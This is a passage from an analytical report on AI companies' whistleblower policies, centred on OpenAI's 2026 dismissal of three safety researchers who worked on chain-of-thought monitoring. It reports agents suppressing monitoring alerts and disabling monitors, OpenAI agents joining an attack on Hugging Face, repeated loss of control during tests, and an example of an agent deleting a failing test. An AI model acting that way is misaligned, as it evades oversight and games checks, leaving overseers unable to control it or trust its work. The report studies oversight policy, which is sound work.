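AIWI credited OpenAI with creating a separate category for safety concerns and setting deadlines, although those deadlines cover only misconduct. It also found that the policy omitted four SB 53 requirements: monthly updates to the person who reported, quarterly reports to directors, a yearly notice of employees' rights, and a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of these in practice, so the omissions don't prove that it is breaking the law.

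AIWI suggested that OpenAI might be treating all its employees as "covered employees" under SB 53, because the policy lets anyone use the anonymous line. That reading seems too generous to OpenAI, because the line was open to everyone before SB 53 existed.

### The Right to Warn principles

The table compares company policies with the letter's four principles. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI share a column because none of them had published a policy to assess.

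| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Criticism | Partly met: May 2024 message to former staff, reported by Bloomberg | Partly met: McCandlish's July 2024 statement | Unknown: AIWI |
| 2. Anonymous reporting | Partly met: 2026 policy | Partly met: 2025 policy on RSP breaches | Unknown: AIWI |
| 3. Open discussion | Partly met: 2026 policy | Partly met: October 2026 agreement with METR, reported by The Wall Street Journal | Unknown: AIWI |
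| 4. Going public | Not met: 2026 policy | Unknown: other policies unpublished | Unknown: AIWI |

Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to what the letter asked for on criticism, because OpenAI kept its mutual non-disparagement clauses and never ruled out excluding critics from share sales. But McCandlish made no promise about clauses that Anthropic might negotiate individually in future. Neither company's anonymous reporting channel sends reports to a regulator or an independent organisation, which the letter had asked for.

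OpenAI partly meets the principle of open discussion because staff can go to regulators and Congress but generally not to the public. It fails the fourth principle because it treats any unauthorised leak to the media as misconduct, even if every other process has failed.

### What prompted the changes

Public pressure probably explains why OpenAI published its whistleblower policy in October 2024. The scandal over the exit agreements had begun five months earlier, and two members of Congress had asked in August whether the federal government needed to intervene, according to Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024). It's less clear that pressure changed the rules themselves, because OpenAI had told The Washington Post in July that it already had a whistleblower policy.

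Anthropic began removing its non-disparagement clauses two weeks after Vox's first article about OpenAI, which was probably not a coincidence. It publicly acknowledged them only after critics raised the subject online.

OpenAI's current policy is dated eleven days after SB 53 took effect. The law is clearly why OpenAI tells staff in the policy that they can use the California attorney general's hotline to report a breach of SB 53 or a potentially catastrophic safety issue. The EU appendix is likewise a response to the EU's whistleblower directive.

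OpenAI broadened its definition of a safety concern, gave Compliance a larger role and set deadlines. These changes match AIWI's recommendations, but OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so nobody outside the company can say with confidence why it made the changes.

Anthropic's reason for publishing its whistleblowing policy in December 2025 is also hard to determine. AIWI wrote that Anthropic was the first company to do this without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. But SB 53 was about to take effect, and Anthropic published its framework for complying with the law that same month. AIWI had also been lobbying companies in private, Transformer reported. SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, so AIWI's campaign may have persuaded Anthropic to do so.

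### Why a written policy may not protect anyone

AIWI interviewed current and former staff of leading AI companies and found that many didn't know about or understand their employer's reporting system. One person in its survey felt uncomfortable even asking about it. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training, which could discourage people from using the system.

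Even an employee who knows the rules may not be able to enforce them. Most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason unless a law forbids it. AIWI points out that a company policy doesn't create legal rights unless the company clearly says so and doesn't disclaim them in its contracts. An employee in California could argue that the policy was an implied promise, but a signed at-will contract would usually defeat this argument. If OpenAI broke its own rule against retaliation and no law covered her report, she might have no case.

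OpenAI strongly encourages staff to raise concerns internally, but those who do only that can lack legal protection. The US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. A researcher who told Compliance that OpenAI was misleading investors would need to tell the SEC as well to be protected under the act.

AIWI cites figures that suggest this risk is serious. About 75% of SEC whistleblower award winners had first raised the problem internally, while 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. If both figures described the same group, people who started internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation. This estimate is rough because award winners aren't typical whistleblowers, but a higher risk makes sense, since a company can't punish someone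 for a report it doesn't know about.

OpenAI also decides what counts as mishandling information. Its policy lists "mishandling restricted data" and the unauthorised use of "alternative communication channels" as misconduct but defines neither. Suppose a researcher warns METR on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, that a monitor has stopped working. OpenAI could decide that the app was an unauthorised channel and the information was restricted, dismiss her for misconduct, and still say it had never punished anyone for raising concerns.

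OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers told The Wall Street Journal that they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

Companies do need rules like these. An engineer who copies a model's weights to her own laptop shouldn't be able to keep her job by filing a safety complaint. But OpenAI writes the rule, investigates the breach and decides the punishment. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that a company under voluntary self-policing shares only what it wants to. AIWI, which Koch leads, had made the more modest suggestion that staff be able to appeal to a body such as the Safety and Security Committee when they disagree with the outcome of a report. OpenAI's current policy doesn't include such an appeal.

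## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three say they leaked nothing, and that OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside evaluators. Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter.

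Most of the earlier critics resigned before speaking in public. Korbak, Balesni and Wang had been trying to change OpenAI from the inside and published their complaints only after they lost their jobs.

### What the three worked on

Since late 2024 OpenAI has sold reasoning models, which write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This helps with safety because a person or another AI system can read the reasoning for signs of misbehavior. For example, if an agent asked to fix a program writes that it will delete the failing test instead, a monitor can stop it before it does.

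Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that AI companies should preserve this ability. The Wall Street Journal reported that Wang and leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors. They were concerned about a model that reasons internally, in numbers nobody can read, and writes little of it down. If such a model were also more capable, any company that held back alone could lose customers to competitors that built it.

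At OpenAI, Balesni tried to get companies to jointly commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. He and Korbak also worked on the company's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's separate inquiry.

Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. She had also campaigned for a slowdown. In July, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for "pacing", or slowing the development of the most advanced systems so that safety work can catch up. The three researchers credit Wang with coining the term, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

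### From the Astra article to the dismissals

In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would make models' reasoning harder to read. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

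METR soon contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack, which gave him an official role too. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal. The company's managers disagreed about how much METR should see. Korbak argued for more access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

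On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he worried publicly about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI released Astra two days later. Koch and two co-authors point out that OpenAI's paper on Astra describes it as harder to monitor. That supports the article's main safety point, but it doesn't confirm that Astra used the technique.

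Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was investigating a leak. In late September its security team called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and some others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source and asked to see his Signal chats with Greenblatt. On some of the phones, the investigators found that the chats were set to delete messages automatically.

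About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord, in which companies agreed to work with an outside auditor. Koch and his co-authors see hypocrisy in OpenAI promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissing people for sharing it. Their criticism is fair only if the three researchers shared what OpenAI had authorised them to share, which is disputed.

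### The two accounts

OpenAI has made its case in short statements to reporters and on X, and the researchers have made theirs in posts, interviews and a joint letter.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They violated clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | The stated reasons were a pretext |
| Did they share secrets? | It found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter describes | None of them shared confidential information with anyone outside |
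| What did Korbak do wrong? | No public details | OpenAI told him it was the way he communicated with METR |
| What did Balesni do wrong? | No public details | OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations |
| What did Wang do wrong? | Her access to an executive's email wasn't itself the problem | OpenAI told her it was for repeatedly accessing that email |
| Was using Signal a breach? | It wasn't approved, but it wasn't the only reason | Disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" |
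| Did they get reasons in writing? | It generally keeps employment matters private | No |

Neither side disputes that Korbak's job included talking to METR, that some of the researchers used Signal, or that Wang could open an executive's email.

Nobody has publicly shown that any of the three gave confidential information to Greenblatt or to a reporter, or that Greenblatt was The Information's source, which he denies. OpenAI hasn't said what the larger breach of trust was. Korbak's belief that OpenAI dismissed the three for raising concerns is also unproven.

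The disappearing messages make this harder to resolve. If they are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether there was a leak.

OpenAI had a reasonable objection to disappearing messages here, though Korbak is right that many people in Silicon Valley use them routinely. On 10 August dozens of members of Congress, led by Texas Democrat Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI for more information about its security failures, including the logs of the attack (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). A company facing official questions can get into serious trouble if its staff discuss the subject in messages that delete themselves. However, OpenAI hasn't publicly given this as a reason, and its spokeswoman treated Signal as only part of the case.

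OpenAI's account of what the three did wrong became vaguer over time, leaving outsiders less to check, although its statements don't contradict one another. On 1 October, according to Common Dreams' summary, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. By 9 October, Forlini reported, the company was describing a pattern of misconduct involving several violations and didn't link the dismissals to METR. It told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the three's work with an outside evaluator.

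OpenAI's case against Wang looks the weakest. She says the company gave her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she asked for its removal almost a year before her dismissal. She says that in September she opened one sensitive email by mistake, reported it within minutes and didn't share its contents. In its statement of 9 October, OpenAI wrote that it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. If Wang's account is complete, her dismissal is hard to reconcile with that statement. But OpenAI told her she had accessed the email repeatedly. The company's records should show how often she opened the inbox and when.

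Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, calls the reasons weak and probably pretextual, partly because OpenAI gave each person a different one in meetings held at the same time. The different reasons are not very suspicious on their own, since a search for one leak can turn up unrelated breaches by several people. Companies also often hold such meetings at the same time so that nobody can warn a colleague. The lack of any written explanation is more troubling, because a company that had found clear violations could easily have listed them.

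A third possible explanation is that OpenAI suspected the three were connected with the leak, failed to prove it, and dismissed them for smaller breaches that it would otherwise have overlooked. That would explain the phones, the varied reasons and the talk of lost trust. This is only a guess, but it doesn't require OpenAI to be hostile to safety research or the researchers to be lying.

The three were also natural suspects whether or not they did anything wrong, because they had written a paper together about the danger the article described and at least two of them knew Greenblatt. But Greenblatt had written his proposal before Balesni wrote his, and staff at several companies were already discussing such designs that summer. He could have known a good deal about the subject without anyone at OpenAI leaking to him.

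A conflict was likely because Balesni wanted companies to agree not to use certain designs, and a company's plans for its next design are among its most valuable secrets. A general proposal such as "don't build models that reason without writing" is safe to share, but one precise enough to bind the companies would have to describe the banned designs, and a competitor could learn from the description.

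### The open letter and OpenAI's answer

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to preserve the ability to monitor advanced models, keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, and protect open discussion between its own safety researchers and outside ones.

The researchers denied being The Information's source. They were a little more careful about their contacts with outsiders, writing that "at no point do we believe" they had exceeded the mandates of their jobs. OpenAI could disagree about where those mandates ended without accusing them of lying. In the letter, they also wrote that Balesni had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

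OpenAI's leaders had seen the requests before the public did. On 7 October an unnamed research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and didn't dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI repeated both points in public on 9 October. In the full statement, carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also says it "championed their voices" and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

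Agreeing with the letter required little of OpenAI, because the requests were general. The company said that preserving the ability to monitor models needed "an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", but it didn't commit to avoiding any particular design. Wang replied on X, "Let's see how that pans out."

The three researchers had warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, but METR was among the four evaluators that OpenAI announced on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in only one large training run, however, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey.

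Thezvi reported that all three former employees criticised the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. He wrote that he asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer. Thezvi added that none of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

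The three also said that their dismissals had frightened their former colleagues. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that people still at the company were afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He has a reason to believe this, and no current employee has confirmed it by name, though that would be expected whether or not it's true. The worry is reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. A researcher who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which of her own conversations with METR might get her dismissed, so it is safest to have fewer of them. Korbak asked companies to write clear rules on how staff can deal with auditors.

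OpenAI could reduce this problem by telling the three what it thinks they did. It has a legitimate reason not to tell the public, since it may face a defamation suit if it accuses someone of leaking and can't prove it. But that doesn't explain why it gave the researchers nothing in writing. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns, so their privacy isn't much of an obstacle either.

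### Questions from House Democrats

Casar had been pressing OpenAI since the summer. The company answered his August letter on the 31st, and two days later he called the reply insufficient because OpenAI hadn't released the logs. When news of the dismissals broke on 1 October, he wrote, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers", and said he would demand transparency.

He and 19 other House Democrats sent it on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, reports that they put 11 sets of questions to Altman and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

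The lawmakers also asked Altman to keep the company's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place, and to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

Their letter also contains an allegation that may matter more than the dismissals. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI hadn't mentioned these warnings in its August reply to Casar. This looks like the same problem William Saunders described to the Senate in 2024, when he said OpenAI often set release dates before deciding how much safety work to do.

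OpenAI had not published a reply by the start of December 2026, and it could ignore the deadline without penalty. After Democrats take control of the House in January, a committee could demand the investigation file instead of asking for a summary.

### California's lawsuit

By the start of December, none of the three had announced a lawsuit, and no public body had announced an inquiry into the dismissals. But on 16 November, the day OpenAI named its four assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack.

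California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair business practices and public nuisance laws, not its employment law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper monitoring despite knowing they were dangerous, and that it had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. He blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

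According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cited two of OpenAI's own disclosures. In early October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. These disclosures support the concern about loss of monitoring that Korbak had been raising for months, but they have no bearing on why he lost his job.

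OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that Bonta was singling the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with the attorney general's office.

The lawsuit could still reveal facts about the dismissals. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Korbak and Balesni are obvious witnesses because they investigated the attack from inside OpenAI. A confidentiality agreement generally can't stop someone from testifying under a court order.

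### Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024

Wang wrote that the three "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". The closest earlier case is Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 along with Pavel Izmailov, who had moved from that team to work on reasoning. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, and that it wasn't clear what information the company thought the two men had leaked.

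Aschenbrenner described the supposed leak in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had shown three outside researchers a document on the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in the rest, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was harmless because the Superalignment team had publicly given itself four years from July 2023.

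He also said that before the dismissal a company lawyer had asked about his views on AI progress and government involvement, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* noted that Aschenbrenner appeared not to be among the 95% of employees who signed the November 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return.

Nearly all this detail comes from Aschenbrenner, and thezvi introduced the story as what happened "at least according to Leopold".

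Aschenbrenner's case resembles Balesni's in that both men shared a safety document with outside researchers and say they first removed the sensitive parts. OpenAI decided that Aschenbrenner had missed something, and may have decided the same about Balesni. Safety researchers are poor judges of what a competitor would find useful, and managers worried about competitors may treat almost any plan as a secret. The obvious remedy is for someone else to approve the document before it leaves the company. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about the proposal, but it isn't public whether anyone checked the text he sent.

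Aschenbrenner could name the sentence that OpenAI objected to, so readers can decide whether giving a rough date for AGI justified dismissing him. Korbak, Balesni and Wang can't point to such a sentence. But Korbak has a defence that Aschenbrenner lacked, because OpenAI had assigned him to work with the outsiders in question.

### Did any law protect them?

Based on the public facts, no law in force appears to have clearly protected the three. Since OpenAI employs most of its staff at will, each would have to show that it dismissed them for an illegal reason.

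Their conversations with outsiders were almost certainly unprotected, because neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers reports to an evaluator such as METR. Grassley's federal bill might have covered Korbak's, since OpenAI had brought METR in, but Congress hasn't passed it.

Their internal warnings give them a better argument. Korbak says he raised concerns about monitoring for months, and Balesni says he spoke to a director and an executive. Both men probably qualify as covered employees under SB 53, because their work concerned models that might escape monitoring. But a warning that future designs might hide a model's reasoning is probably too general to meet the law's requirement of a specific danger. If Korbak had told his manager that a particular model was running without a working monitor and might attack a hospital network, his claim would be much stronger.

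Section 1102.5 would help any of the three who had reported a breach of the law, such as a failure to follow OpenAI's published safety framework, but none of them has publicly described making such a report.

Casar and others have called the three whistleblowers, but the word fits awkwardly because a whistleblower discloses something, and the three insist that they disclosed nothing. If they're telling the truth, they lost their jobs over authorised contacts and internal arguments. If OpenAI is right, they did disclose information, but to people whom whistleblower law doesn't recognise as recipients.

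Wang might have a separate claim. California forbids employers to use the threat of dismissal to control their workers' political activity, and its courts have read "political activity" broadly enough to include support for a public cause. Signing a letter that calls for an international effort to slow AI development could count. She would need evidence that OpenAI dismissed her because of the letter, which may be harder to show because OpenAI's leaders had themselves endorsed the idea of pacing AI development by the time September ended.

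OpenAI's request to see the phones was probably lawful. California generally bars employers from asking workers to show them personal accounts and messages, but makes an exception when the employer reasonably believes the material is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. A leak inquiry fits that exception if OpenAI had some reason to connect these particular people with the leak and used the messages only for the investigation.

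A whistleblower suit could force OpenAI to explain the dismissals. If one of the three showed that a protected report had contributed to the dismissal, the company would struggle to prove that it had other sufficient reasons without revealing what its investigation found. The three generally have three years to sue under section 1102.5 and one year to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, so they still had plenty of time in December 2026.
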